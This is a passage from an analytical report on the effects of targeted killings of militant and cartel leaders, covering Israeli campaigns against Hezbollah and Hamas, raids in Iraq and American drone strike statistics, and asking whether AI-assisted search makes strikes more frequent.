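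Nobody can observe secret recruitment directly, so the terror-stock model estimates it from the bombings. If a wave of bombings leads Israel to kill more militants, and the wave then continues for other reasons, the killings may wrongly appear in the model to have caused the later bombings. The case for arrests has a similar problem. The bombings began to decline just as Israel's army retook Palestinian cities in the West Bank, in an operation that began in March 2002. The operation made mass arrests possible, but it also put soldiers in the streets and destroyed bomb factories. We can't tell from the timing alone how much the arrests contributed.

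### Three measures of the same killings

Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, examined the same Palestinian uprising, the second intifada, week by week. In their main count, 82 Israeli operations killed their target between September 2000 and April 2004, and 19 did not. In the week after a successful operation, Palestinian attacks killed about 1.1 fewer Israelis than their model would otherwise predict. Over periods of two to twelve weeks, the killings made no detectable difference.

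Jaeger and Paserman found that Israeli deaths fell most for attacks that originated in the district where the targeted killing took place. This suggests that the operations disabled local cells, which then recovered within weeks. Greater alertness would explain the quiet week less well, because it should have stopped attackers from every Palestinian district about equally. Jaeger and Paserman also found that Israel killed about one more Palestinian in targeted killings in the week after each fatal suicide attack, which supports the worry that bombings lead to targeted killings as well as the reverse.

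Deaths can fall even while more bombers set out, if Israel stops more of them. Jaeger and Paserman therefore also counted suicide attacks that killed no Israelis, and compared each month's total with the number of successful targeted killings the month before. In their equation, K killings change the number of attempts by

1.341K − 0.226K².

Three killings in a month lead to about two extra attempts, the largest increase. At about six killings, attempts return to the level expected with no killings, and with more killings they fall below it. The Israeli military's count, which includes attacks it prevented, gives a similar curve.

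This result implies that a few killings provoke a group while many suppress it, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about AI. Only four months in the data had five or more killings, and the downward bend narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The formula also gives absurd answers outside the range of the data. It predicts that eight killings would prevent 3.7 attempts, although the conflict averaged only about 2.4 suicide attacks a month. Jaeger and Paserman stress that the suppressing effect appears at levels of killing that Israel almost never reached.

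Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, tested whether about 151 Israeli killings deterred, provoked or disrupted attacks, and whether killings worked better alongside army raids. They allowed for delays of up to four weeks and found no meaningful effect in either direction. They included attacks that Israel had foiled, but they also counted suicide bombings together with shootings and rockets. If killings led militants to replace a few bombings with several shootings, their total might not reflect the improvement.

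These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a killing could save lives for a week, inspire more attempts the next month, and leave the total number of attacks much the same. Jaeger and Paserman suspect that the killings, the barrier Israel built around the West Bank, and Israel's restrictions on movement all helped reduce violence in the long run, but their method could not test this.

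All these models also treat violence as a result of the number of militants and their anger, but leaders can decide to stop attacking to stay alive. Kirchofer argues in *Targeted Killings and Compellence* that Israel's killings worked on Hamas in this way. A group whose leaders make this choice may keep all its fighters, so a fall in attacks need not mean that the group is weaker.

### How long a commander lasts

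The effect of killing commanders depends mostly on how long each one stays in the job compared with how long he takes to learn it. Suppose a new commander needs six months to become competent. Commanders who last 24 months are then competent for 75 percent of their time in the job, while those who last eight months are competent for only 25 percent. An attacker who kills each commander within six months never faces a competent one, even if each is replaced quickly.

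The example assumes that every commander lasts equally long. If commanders instead die at random times, with the same average tenures of 24 and eight months, they are competent for about 78 and 47 percent of the time, because a few last for years. (With a learning time L and an average tenure T, the share is e^(−L/T).) Tripling the rate of killing still does real damage, but less than in the example.

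A group can also shorten the time successors need to learn the job by training deputies, choosing people who have done similar work, or breaking the job into smaller parts. Faster killing gives it a strong reason to do so, though Price argued that many leaders are reluctant to prepare a successor.

Researchers have not measured learning times directly, but a loss of skill should change the kind of attacks a group carries out. Klein compared Islamic State attacks in Iraq and Syria before and after the death of its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in October 2019. Suicide bombings fell from 10 percent of attacks before his death to one of 62 in the two months after it. Average casualties per attack fell from 11.2 to 4.1, but the earlier average includes the years when the group ruled cities. When Klein used only attacks from 2018 and 2019, the difference in casualties was no longer statistically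 significant.

Rapid losses can damage trust as well as skill, and a group may then lose more members as it hunts for spies. American strikes killed several important Islamic State members in the spring of 2016, and the group executed at least 43 suspected spies between April and June, according to Klein. Mir found similar suspicion in Pakistan.

### Hezbollah's collapse and recovery

Hezbollah should have been hard to destroy by killing its leaders. In 2024 it was 42 years old and had a bureaucracy, a large following among Lebanon's Shia Muslims and a powerful foreign sponsor. Jordan or Price would have counted each of these in its favour. In ten days that September, Israel blew up hundreds of Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, killed the leaders of the group's elite Radwan Force in a single air strike, and then killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah since 1992. A few days later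 it killed his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine. Neither Jordan nor Price had data on such a group losing so many commanders so quickly.

Hezbollah's command briefly stopped working. "For ten days, no one answered calls," one member told the French newspaper Le Figaro, according to Iran International's *Iran helped Hezbollah rebuild command structure in Lebanon*. About two weeks after Nasrallah's death, Iranian officers arrived under Esmail Ghaani, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations. They rebuilt the military structure within ten days, though the political leadership remained vacant. Killing a whole tier at once seems to have caused a breakdown in command that the studies of single leaders missed, but it lasted only weeks.

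Even those weeks are hard to attribute to the killings alone. The exploding pagers had already crippled Hezbollah's communications, so some calls may have gone unanswered because people were afraid to pick up a device. Israeli troops also entered southern Lebanon four days after Nasrallah died. And Hezbollah kept firing. On 24 November, three days before the ceasefire, it launched about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel.

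The ground war did much of the lasting damage to Hezbollah. According to Lawfare, an American national security publication, Israeli ground operations destroyed much of the group's rocket stockpile and crippled its ground forces. Hezbollah never organised an effective defence, probably because it had no strategy for the war or because its command communications had collapsed. If the second explanation is right, the killings made the ground operations more successful, which fits Johnston's view that removing leaders works best as part of a wider campaign.

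Nasrallah's successor, Naim Qassem, later said Israel had killed nearly 5,000 fighters and wounded 13,000, or about 45 percent of an estimated pre-war force of 40,000. By comparison, the 254 deaths Alma counted from targeted killings during the truce were about 0.6 percent of that force.

Still, 254 deaths in little more than a year is fast by historical standards. That is more than 15 a month, well above the six at which Jaeger and Paserman's curve predicted less violence. Hezbollah did hold its fire for almost the whole period, but the number of attacks didn't reflect its recovery. Alma judged that Hezbollah was rebuilding faster than Israel could disrupt it, and that the Radwan Force was back to roughly its pre-war strength of about 5,000.

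Hezbollah's recovery was uneven. Alma estimated that it had at most a third of its pre-war stock of 75,000 rockets and missiles. Hezbollah also reportedly arrested at least 21 people on suspicion of helping Israel find its members. It struggled to fill some posts, especially senior ones, so Alma recommends killing more senior and mid-level commanders. But Israel also has to find an opportunity to strike. The most senior man it killed during the truce was Haytham Ali Tabatabai, Hezbollah's military chief, who died in Beirut in November 2025. Israeli officials had been looking for an opportunity for months, according to Ynetnews' *Israel zeroes in on Hezbollah’s next generation*.

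Tabatabai died less than a year after the ceasefire, so he had little time to rebuild the force. But Hezbollah still had experienced people to replace him, since two of the three possible successors Alma named had already commanded other units. Those two would need less time to learn the job.

### An organisation built to lose its commanders

Hezbollah also changed its structure. In the years before 2024, it had grown into something like a conventional army, with long chains of command that Israel could break by killing the people at the top. One source told Middle East Eye it was like a heavy cart that needed a whole team of strong horses to pull it. After the war, surviving commanders went back to an older model of scattered, semi-independent units that follow general guidance for different scenarios instead of waiting for constant orders.

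*How Iran's IRGC rebooted Hezbollah to be ready for war*, published by Ynetnews, cites two sources who told Reuters that about 100 officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards arrived shortly after the ceasefire and replaced Hezbollah's hierarchy with small units that knew little about each other's operations. An opinion article in Middle East Eye describes four levels of command, designed so that a death or capture leaves no gap, and a return to couriers and handwritten notes. It suggests that this may be why Israel had not managed to find the new senior leaders.

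The new structure was tested in March 2026, when Hezbollah entered the war in support of Iran. Early in the fighting, Ynetnews' *Not crumbling, not collapsing* reported that many of its commanders were younger and less experienced than their predecessors, and that Israel had killed about 300 members since the war began. The Radwan Force kept fighting even after losing its commander for the southern sector, and Hezbollah did not have another period like the ten days in 2024 when nobody answered the phone.

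We would expect this from comparing commanders' tenure with the time they need to learn the job, if the group makes each commander's job easier. A local commander with 30 men and a plan for his own village has less to learn than one who must coordinate thousands. But Hezbollah became harder to decapitate partly by giving up some of what its commanders used to do. A force organised this way will struggle to mount a large offensive, and messages carried by courier are slow.

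### Hezbollah's condition in late 2026

In September 2026, experts told Agence France-Presse that Hezbollah was exposed but far from defeated, according to Naharnet's *Where does Israel's destruction of underground Hezbollah base leave the group?* (2026). Israel occupied part of southern Lebanon and had just blown up a Hezbollah tunnel headquarters that took two decades to build. Hezbollah had lost its weapons supply route through Syria because the new government there was hostile, and Lebanon's president and prime minister had vowed to disarm it. It had not claimed an attack since 20 June, though Israel accused it of several. A retired Lebanese general said it still held larger facilities further north and positions in the east.

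Later reports describe Hezbollah as still trying to recover. Naharnet's *Israeli report* (2026) quotes The Jerusalem Post as writing, on the second anniversary of Nasrallah's death, that Hezbollah was "still struggling to rebuild its command structure". An Israeli security official told The Jerusalem Post's *Hezbollah rebuilding military capabilities in Beirut, Lebanon* that the group was making a major effort to regain operational experience. Naharnet's *Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics, drone warfare ahead of potential Israeli incursion* (2026) cites a November report in the Lebanese newspaper al-Modon that Hezbollah had reorganised its fighters into small cells, abandoned communication networks that Israel could intercept, and planned to rely on drones and improvised bombs against an Israeli invasion.

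Tal Beeri, an analyst at Alma, titled a 2026 opinion article *From a large terror army to a decentralized guerilla threat*, which is probably the fairest short description of the change. Hezbollah has lost much of its ability to fight as an army, but it has survived and can still fight as a guerrilla force.

The killing of commanders probably caused much of the confusion in autumn 2024 and some of the lasting loss of skill. It can't explain the closure of the route through Syria, and it contributed to the loss of land, tunnels and rockets only by weakening the group's defence. Israel inflicted those losses with thousands of bombs and an occupying army. A state that could find people cheaply but had no army nearby should not expect to weaken a similar group as much.

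The killings also left much of Hezbollah's civilian organisation in place. Kleiman (2026), in *Why does Hezbollah still stand?*, reports that the military wing had lost many senior figures but the wider leadership was almost untouched. A Lebanese researcher told him this was the main reason the government in Beirut was reluctant to confront Hezbollah over its weapons. As Hezbollah's fighters became harder to find, Israel targeted the group's civilian support base, which *From shock to adaptation* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes as a response to Hezbollah's reorganisation. That has driven people from their homes and deepened sectarian tensions, which may help Hezbollah recruit.

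### Hamas replaced its dead with novices

Hamas fits the terror-stock model more closely, because it lost both its leaders and a large part of its membership. After the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel killed Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, and its military chief, Mohammed Deif. It then killed Yahya Sinwar, who had planned the attack and succeeded Haniyeh. Sinwar's brother Mohammed, who took over much of the military command, died in May 2025. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. Reuters reported an American intelligence estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 recruits since the war began.

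In the model's terms, Hamas was near the point where its size holds steady, despite losses many times greater than in any earlier Israeli campaign. But nobody can work out b from these figures, because most of the dead fighters died in a full-scale war that also killed tens of thousands of civilians and destroyed most of Gaza's buildings. People had many reasons to join Hamas, including revenge for their families, and the deaths of its commanders may have been a minor one.

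Counting fighters also misses a decline in their quality. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, and Hamas used them for simple security work, according to Reuters. They could police a street but not repeat an operation like the one in October 2023. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas's armed men quickly reappeared in the parts of Gaza that Israel did not occupy and attacked rival clans. Two years of killing had ruined Hamas as an organised army, but it was still the strongest Palestinian force in the territory.

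AI also shouldn't be credited with every success, as Sinwar's death shows. Israel had hunted him for a year with advanced targeting systems, but an ordinary patrol ran into him by chance in Rafah in October 2024. The soldiers didn't know whom they had killed until they examined the body.

### Mexico's cartels and the fight to succeed

Mexico's drug cartels are an example of groups that are very lucrative to lead. In 2006 the government began an aggressive campaign to capture or kill cartel leaders. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), by Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, compared violence in municipalities where a cartel lost a leader or lieutenant with violence in similar municipalities where no cartel did.

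Removing a cartel leader led to more killings among traffickers, mostly in the first six months, and to a longer-lasting rise in homicides among the general population. Removing a lieutenant seemed to increase violence only in places on the main transport routes. This is probably because a leader's death starts a contest for the whole business, while a lieutenant's death matters most if he controlled a valuable road or border crossing. Homicides in the general population may have stayed high for longer because the leader had kept local gunmen in check, much as Rigterink suggests for militants.

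Recent events fit this pattern. In July 2024 American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel, after a son of his former partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán flew him to the United States. Zambada says he was kidnapped. That September the two families' factions went to war in the state of Sinaloa, and well over a thousand people died in the first year. In February 2026 Mexican soldiers killed Nemesio Oseguera, who led the rival Jalisco New Generation Cartel, and within hours his followers were burning vehicles and blocking roads across much of the country. Yet by the government's count, homicides nationwide fell sharply in 2025, so even a severe local war doesn't necessarily raise the national total.

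Cartels are an imperfect comparison for Hezbollah and Hamas because they fight mainly over money, and a rival can take over a smuggling route more easily than a religious following. But Calderón and colleagues' finding on lieutenants is some of the only evidence on what happens when a state targets people lower in the ranks. It suggests that the effect of killing a minor figure depends less on his title than on what he controlled. A government that picks targets because they are easy to find may not know what they control.

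## Do cheaper strikes mean more strikes?

Cheaper strikes probably mean more strikes, but how many more depends on how many worthwhile targets there are and on what else restrains the government. The best historical evidence comes from Iraq, where American special operations raids rose more than sixteenfold in two years as the raiders got better at finding people. American drone strikes fit the idea less well, because their number has risen and fallen with wars, rules and presidents while the technology kept improving. It once changed by a factor of twelve in a single year.

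### From one target to a list

A government orders a strike when the target's death is worth more to it than the cost of finding and striking the target plus the political damage. If there is only one target, a lower cost either leads the government to strike or changes nothing. To estimate how many strikes a government will add, we need to know how quickly the value of its targets falls as it moves from the most valuable to the least.

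Suppose the most important target is worth 100 to the government, the second 50, the third 33 and the nth 100/n. If each strike has a total cost of 10, the government stops at the tenth target, who is worth 10. The ten deaths are worth about 293 and cost 100, so the net benefit is about 193. If the cost per strike falls to 1, the government continues to the hundredth target. The hundred deaths are worth about 519 and also cost 100, so the net benefit rises to about 419.

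The government spends 100 in both cases, so no one could tell from its budget that it was killing ten times as many people. The 90 extra strikes are worth about 2.5 each on average, compared with 29 for the first ten.

That leaves little margin if each strike also does harm that the government ignores, such as killing bystanders or setting a precedent for other states. With a harm of h per strike, the net benefit is 193 − 10h when strikes are expensive and 419 − 100h when they are cheap, so cheap strikes produce a lower net benefit once h exceeds about 2.5. At that level of harm, a government with cheap strikes that counted the harm would stop at the 28th target, for a net benefit of about 295, while one that ignored it would continue to the 100th and get about 169.

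The tenfold increase in strikes generously assumes that the whole cost of a strike falls and that the list of targets is long. AI mainly reduces the cost of search. If a strike's original cost of 10 consists of 5 for search, 1 for delivery and 4 for politics, free search would only double the number of strikes, from 10 to 20. And if an armed group has only 12 members worth killing, the government can add just two strikes, however cheap they become.

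### In Iraq, one raid led to the next

The task force that hunted Zarqawi was slow to find people at the start of the war. It carried out ten operations against his network in April 2004, according to the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, counts 18 raids across Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. The task force kept up roughly that monthly rate into 2009.

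In 2004, General McChrystal's task force was limited more by a lack of leads than by a lack of soldiers. Teams sometimes sat idle for days waiting for intelligence, while captured computer files piled up unread in storage rooms. His officers began to treat each raid as a way to find the next target. They expanded the interrogation staff from about a dozen people to more than a hundred, and bought satellite bandwidth so that specialists in Washington could examine captured files within hours. The task force eventually went from one Predator drone and a helicopter fitted with a camera to dozens of surveillance aircraft. Teams could now raid a house, learn another address and get there the same night.

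Better analysis of captured material has a compounding effect because each raid can produce leads for more raids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each raid leads to 0.8 further targets on average. Ten leads from other sources then support 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 raids in total. If better analysis raises the yield to 0.9, the same ten leads support 100. A modest improvement in analyzing captured phones and files can therefore double the number of raids, and AI is well suited to that work. An air campaign gains less because a missile strike gives the attacker no prisoners to question or phones to search.

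The task force also had more reason to raid, as significant insurgent incidents in Iraq rose from just over 200 a week in early January 2004 to more than 1,400 by September 2006. The commanders went looking for aircraft and analysts because they had concluded that a few excellent raids would not win the war, so some of the new capacity resulted from wanting more raids. But the idle teams of 2004 are good evidence that finding people was the bottleneck. The raids also continued at about the same rate while the violence fell to under 200 incidents a week by the end of 2009. A task force responding only to the threat should have slowed down, although the commanders believed that al-Qaeda in Iraq would recover if they let up.

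The targets moved down the ranks, as the decision rule would predict. The task force first pursued a short list of Saddam Hussein's former officials. By 2006 it was mostly pursuing the mid-level commanders who ran al-Qaeda's bomb workshops, money and communications. McChrystal told Shultz that singling out one key person at a time was "a fool's mission". The task force aimed to remove commanders faster than the group could replace them, so that each replacement would be younger and less experienced.

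### More raids did not settle either war

American officers told Shultz that the raids had broken many of al-Qaeda's networks in Iraq by late 2009. Shultz also credits the 30,000 extra troops sent in 2007, a new counterinsurgency strategy, and the Sunni tribes that turned against al-Qaeda, so nobody can say how much of the fall in violence came from the raids.

Austin Long, a political scientist who advised the US military in Iraq and Afghanistan, describes the record of leadership targeting as "operational success without strategic success". In *The Islamic State's War Machine*, he points out that al-Qaeda in Iraq lost thousands of mid-level and senior leaders between 2003 and 2009, yet survived to become the Islamic State.

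Long thinks the outcome depends on institutionalisation, which is close to what Jordan calls bureaucracy. In *Assessing the Success of Leadership Targeting* (2010), he compares two insurgent groups that fought in Falluja in 2004, al-Qaeda in Iraq and a council led by the cleric Abdullah Janabi. The council had at least as many men and resources but relied on Janabi's personal authority. When American forces retook the city that November, Janabi fled the country and his council collapsed. Al-Qaeda lost a leader in the same battle but regrouped in other towns. It kept records of its members' skills and had officials whose job included identifying a successor.

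Both groups were about a year old, so age, which mattered so much in Jordan's and Price's results, can't explain the difference. But in the battle of Falluja, Janabi's council lost its base and many of its commanders within a month, as well as its leader. Those losses might have destroyed even a better-organised group that had nowhere else to go.

The United States took the Iraqi method to Afghanistan. Officials in Kabul told the Associated Press (2011) that a surge in precision operations there came from the system McChrystal had built in Iraq, and that violence had fallen because the Taliban's replacement leaders lacked expertise. Long had written in 2010 that such operations could disrupt al-Qaeda and temporarily dismantle parts of it, but could not defeat it. *19th Saltzman Working Paper Published by Austin Long* summarises his longer comparison of the two wars, which also found that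 results depended on how the targeted group was organised. The Taliban replaced their dead commanders for two decades and took Kabul in August 2021.

### Drone strikes in three countries

American drone campaigns did not grow steadily as aircraft, cameras and software improved, which suggests that cost was not the main influence on the number of strikes. The yearly figures below come from the think tank New America, as compiled in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). About 5 percent of the compiled strikes used piloted aircraft or other weapons instead of drones.

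| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 57 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 106 |
| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 53 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 42 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 39 |

The early rise in strikes in Pakistan does fit with targets becoming easier to find, since it followed the improvements in surveillance and Pakistani help that Mir describes. New America now counts 122 strikes in the peak year of 2010, instead of the 100 in the table.

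Over the next five years, strikes in Pakistan fell by at least nine-tenths. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) attributes this largely to changes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The United States had about 100,000 soldiers in Afghanistan in 2010 but only 15,000 in 2018, so it had less need for strikes to protect them. Pakistan's army had driven many militants across the border, and much of al-Qaeda's network was dead or had moved to Syria. In terms of the decision rule, there were fewer targets, and they were less valuable.

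The year 2017 is a useful comparison because the same president had the same drones in Somalia, Pakistan and Yemen. The United States carried out 34 operations in Somalia that year, more than twice the previous record, but only 12 strikes in Pakistan from the start of 2017 to June 2018. In Yemen, the military announced at least 120 strikes for 2017, while the previous peak was 56 in 2012, by New America's count. Some of that apparent doubling may come from the change of source, since New America found reports of only 48 operations in Yemen in 2017.

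Finding a target also takes more effort in some places than in others, for reasons that software can't change. According to *Small Footprint Operations 2/13*, a set of leaked American military slides published by The Intercept, targets in Yemen were typically about 500 kilometres from the drones' bases, and some in Somalia were more than 1,000 kilometres away. The journeys used up around half of the surveillance aircraft's flying time. According to the slides, the Obama-era near-certainty rule on civilian harm also increased the surveillance needed and reduced the opportunities to strike. A rule can therefore increase the surveillance a strike requires, as well as forbid some strikes outright.

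### Somalia and the effect of loosening the rules

American strikes in Somalia reached 63 in 2019. They fell to 11 in 2021 and rose slightly to 15 in 2022, according to the Marine Corps Times. US Africa Command's figures, reported in Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026), show that strikes rose from 10 in 2024 to 124 in 2025.

The cost of finding a militant can't have fallen to a twelfth in one year, so cost alone can't explain the increase in strikes in Somalia. The Trump administration had let commanders attack without first getting White House approval, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Doubled Its Airstrikes in Somalia, Surpassing 2024 Levels*. The article also mentions that the Islamic State and al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, kept trying to entrench themselves. Strikes also rose in 2017, after the Pentagon lowered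 the threshold for drone strikes that year and let lower-ranking commanders authorise them, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*.

Strikes also increased outside Somalia. DeCamp's *Trump Administration Shatters the Record for Annual US Airstrikes in Somalia* cites ACLED figures showing that Trump ordered nearly as many air strikes worldwide in the first five months of his second term as Joe Biden had in four years. Many of those strikes were part of a bombing campaign in Yemen from March to May 2025.

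The pace in Somalia then slowed, from about 16 strikes a month in the first quarter of 2026 to about seven a month since. Africa Command had counted 49 strikes by the beginning of April and 68 by 23 June (DeCamp, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, 2026). The total reached 104 by 1 December (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). At the recent rate, 2026 will end below the 2025 record, even though many more people were using Maven Smart System. But the official count may be too low. Somali media reported American strikes in the northeastern region of Puntland in early November that Africa Command denied carrying out.

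Cost can still matter despite these swings, because cheap search can make a change of rules much more powerful. Suppose that, for the earlier list of targets worth 100/n, search and delivery cost 6 per strike and the political penalty is equivalent to another 4. The government orders ten strikes. If a new president removes the political penalty, the number rises to 16. If AI has already reduced the cost of search and delivery to 1, the government orders 20 strikes with the penalty in place and 100 without it. The same decision therefore adds six strikes in the first case and 80 in the second. On this reasoning, the first sign of cheaper targeting might be larger jumps when a government changes its rules, with little visible growth in between.

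Strike counts are also a poor measure of attacks on leaders. Only three of the 19 declared U.S. strikes in Somalia in 2023 targeted leaders, according to New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023*. The American military assessed that the year's strikes killed 118 people, two of whom were named leaders. Most of the strikes under Biden defended partner forces in immediate danger, and AI that helps find a hidden commander would hardly change the number of such strikes.

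American figures also exclude countries that acquire the technology later. The United States has made no recorded strike in Pakistan since mid-2018, but by 2025 Pakistan was using armed drones against targets on its own territory, as New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) notes. A Guardian investigation that DeCamp summarises found that the United Arab Emirates was carrying out undeclared drone strikes in Somalia from an airbase in Puntland, where American intelligence officers also work. Cheaper strikes can increase the number of governments that carry them out, even while one government cuts back.

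### Do voters object less?

Drones could also encourage strikes by making them easier to defend at home, since they don't put a pilot or soldier at risk. For their 2018 book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of the same scenario, such as one with drones and one with ground troops, and compared how many people approved. They found more support for drone strikes than for sending ground troops, but drones had little advantage over piloted aircraft.

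This suggests that the public cares more about keeping soldiers out of danger than about drones in particular. If so, AI that finds a target for an aircraft would do little to raise public support, because the aircraft already keeps soldiers off the ground. AI could raise support more if it let a government replace a ground operation with an air strike. Answers to a hypothetical question also don't reliably predict what a president will order, especially in a place like Somalia, where strikes attract little attention.

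Michal Onderco makes a stronger claim in the European Leadership Network's *AI enables strategic stupidity. That should terrify Europe* (2026). He argues that AI-enabled sensing and targeting have reduced American casualties so much that leaders now approve operations they would once have ruled out. His examples are the war on Iran and the January 2026 raid on Caracas, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By contrast, the United States needed a full ground invasion to remove Saddam Hussein in 2003.

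Onderco's argument is plausible for the Caracas raid, where a network of sensors let American forces adjust their movements as events unfolded. But both operations took place within a few months of each other under the same president, who was unusually willing to take risks. Onderco acknowledges that many people will credit Trump's style of leadership, and two cases are too few to separate its effect from that of the technology.

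Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann were more sceptical about drones in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016). They accepted that drones could lead to more strikes on militants by removing the risk to pilots, and could help authoritarian governments control their own people. But they expected drones to have little effect on wars between states, because the drones of the time were slow and easy to shoot down. The Iran war partly supports their view, since Israel could keep drones over the country only after crippling its air defences. But their doubts concern the aircraft, and software that locates a general is just as useful to the crew of a stealth fighter, so AI could affect decisions that drones alone did not.

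### Has Israel come to rely on killing?

Israel is the clearest case of a country that has become very good at killing leaders and now does it often. Some experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this growing skill was making Israel dependent on assassination and inclined to target a wider range of people. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said Israel had gone too far by turning targeted killing into "a strategy as opposed to an occasional operational necessity".

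Skill at killing leaders could lead to more strikes even if the threat stayed the same. An intelligence service that tracks dozens of officials can offer a prime minister a strike at any moment, while a diplomatic plan or a ground campaign takes months to prepare. A killing also brings quick political rewards. UK Times' *Israel is rapidly killing Iran's top leaders* (2026) points out that targeted killings give politicians achievements they can present as victories, especially in wars without a clear end. A strike can therefore benefit the politician who orders it even if it does nothing to win the war. In 2014, Long similarly warned that leadership targeting could become "the easy answer to hard problems" for the United States.

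The rival explanation is that Israel kills more people because it sees greater threats and has had better opportunities. *Israel's Forever Wars* (Brown, 2026) argues that Israel has moved from deterrence and diplomacy to dominating and degrading its enemies. If so, the strategy changed first, and the killings are one way of carrying it out. The Hamas attack of October 2023 is an obvious reason for such a change, and it had nothing to do with the cost of finding people. Luck and Iranian carelessness also gave Israel opportunities, most of all when Khamenei and his advisers met above ground just before a widely expected war.

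One way to tell the two explanations apart is to see whether Israel stops the killings when the danger recedes. In Lebanon it went on killing Hezbollah members during the truce, as we would expect if killing had become routine. But Hezbollah was rebuilding at the time, so the Israeli government could reasonably say the threat had never gone away.

Israel's decisions about Khamenei are more informative. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that before the twelve-day war of June 2025, their intelligence on his meetings was already good enough to consider a strike. They set the idea aside because Israel and the United States had agreed to concentrate on Iran's nuclear programme. Eight months later, the same circle of advisers was a target in the first wave of attacks. Asked why Israel had taken on the job of killing Iran's leaders, a senior security official said, "There was a need to target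 them. And we could do it." Israel apparently already had the ability in June 2025, but the two governments had not yet decided that the killings were necessary.

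## Did scarce intelligence restrain killing, and what replaces it?

Scarce intelligence limited how many people a government could kill, but it was a poor safeguard against killing the wrong ones. American drone strikes in Pakistan killed far fewer civilians after the Obama administration began to demand better evidence, so rules can probably provide some of the restraint that scarcity once did. But a government can drop its own rules, as the United States did for parts of Somalia in 2017.

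### What scarcity prevented

The hunt for Zarqawi took 600 hours of drone surveillance. When hunting one man took that much surveillance, a military could pursue only a few people at a time, which limited how many it could kill even if the government wanted to kill more.

Scarce intelligence also forced commanders to rank their targets. A drone sent to watch a courier could not watch a bomb-maker, so someone had to argue that the courier mattered more. If both searches require almost no resources, nobody needs to argue this, and the courier goes on the list as well.

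Slow searches also gave analysts time to catch mistakes. In the twenty days between the prisoner's tip and the strike on Zarqawi, they had many chances to notice if they were following the wrong man. Software that turns a phone record into a proposed target within minutes removes those chances unless someone builds in a delay.

AI might not remove all three restraints at once. An army with plenty of software but few bombs would still have to rank its targets. If an army had enough analysts, it could spend a week checking every name and still kill thousands of people.

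### Scarcity also caused mistakes

When identifying people takes a lot of resources, a government may attack them without knowing who they are, as in a signature strike, which targets people for suspicious behaviour. In the early years of the American drone campaigns, that behaviour could be as slight as young men doing jumping jacks at what appeared to be a training camp, according to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021).

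The method fails badly when civilians behave like militants. From the air, a meeting of armed men looks much the same whether they are planning an attack or settling a dispute. *Precise and Popular* (Ansari, 2022) recounts how a drone fired two missiles at a jirga, or council, in the Pakistani district of Datta Khel in 2011 and killed more than 40 tribesmen and local police.

Analysts also tend to see what they expect. *A More Just Drone War Is Within Reach* (2022) describes Pentagon documents, obtained by *The New York Times*, showing that when civilians ran to help the victims of a strike, analysts mistook them for terrorists and American forces then attacked them too.

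Scarce intelligence can even leave less time for doubt, because a target who was hard to find may soon disappear. In April 2018 an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes the military's own review, which found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the targeted vehicle.

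Watching a target for a long time does not guarantee accuracy either. In January 2015 the CIA attacked an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border after hundreds of hours of surveillance. The strike killed two hostages the CIA had not known were inside, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

Cheaper intelligence could therefore prevent some deaths. An attacker who can cheaply compare phone records, camera footage and informants' reports has less excuse for striking a man he hasn't identified. That depends on whether the government uses the savings to check its targets or to add more.

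### A stricter rule in Pakistan

The Obama administration's near-certainty standard is the best test of whether a rule can restrain a government that already has the means to kill. Under President Bush, American officials needed only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not kill civilians. In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would have to meet four conditions. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly and that the strike would harm no civilians.

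Officials told Raman and colleagues that the administration had begun to apply the standard about two years before the speech, so they took July 2011 as the starting date. They used regression discontinuity, which fits one line to monthly civilian deaths before that date and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. If everything else that affects civilian deaths changes gradually, a sudden drop at that point is probably the effect of the standard.

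Their data came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which gives a low and a high estimate of the deaths in each strike. They used the midpoint.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
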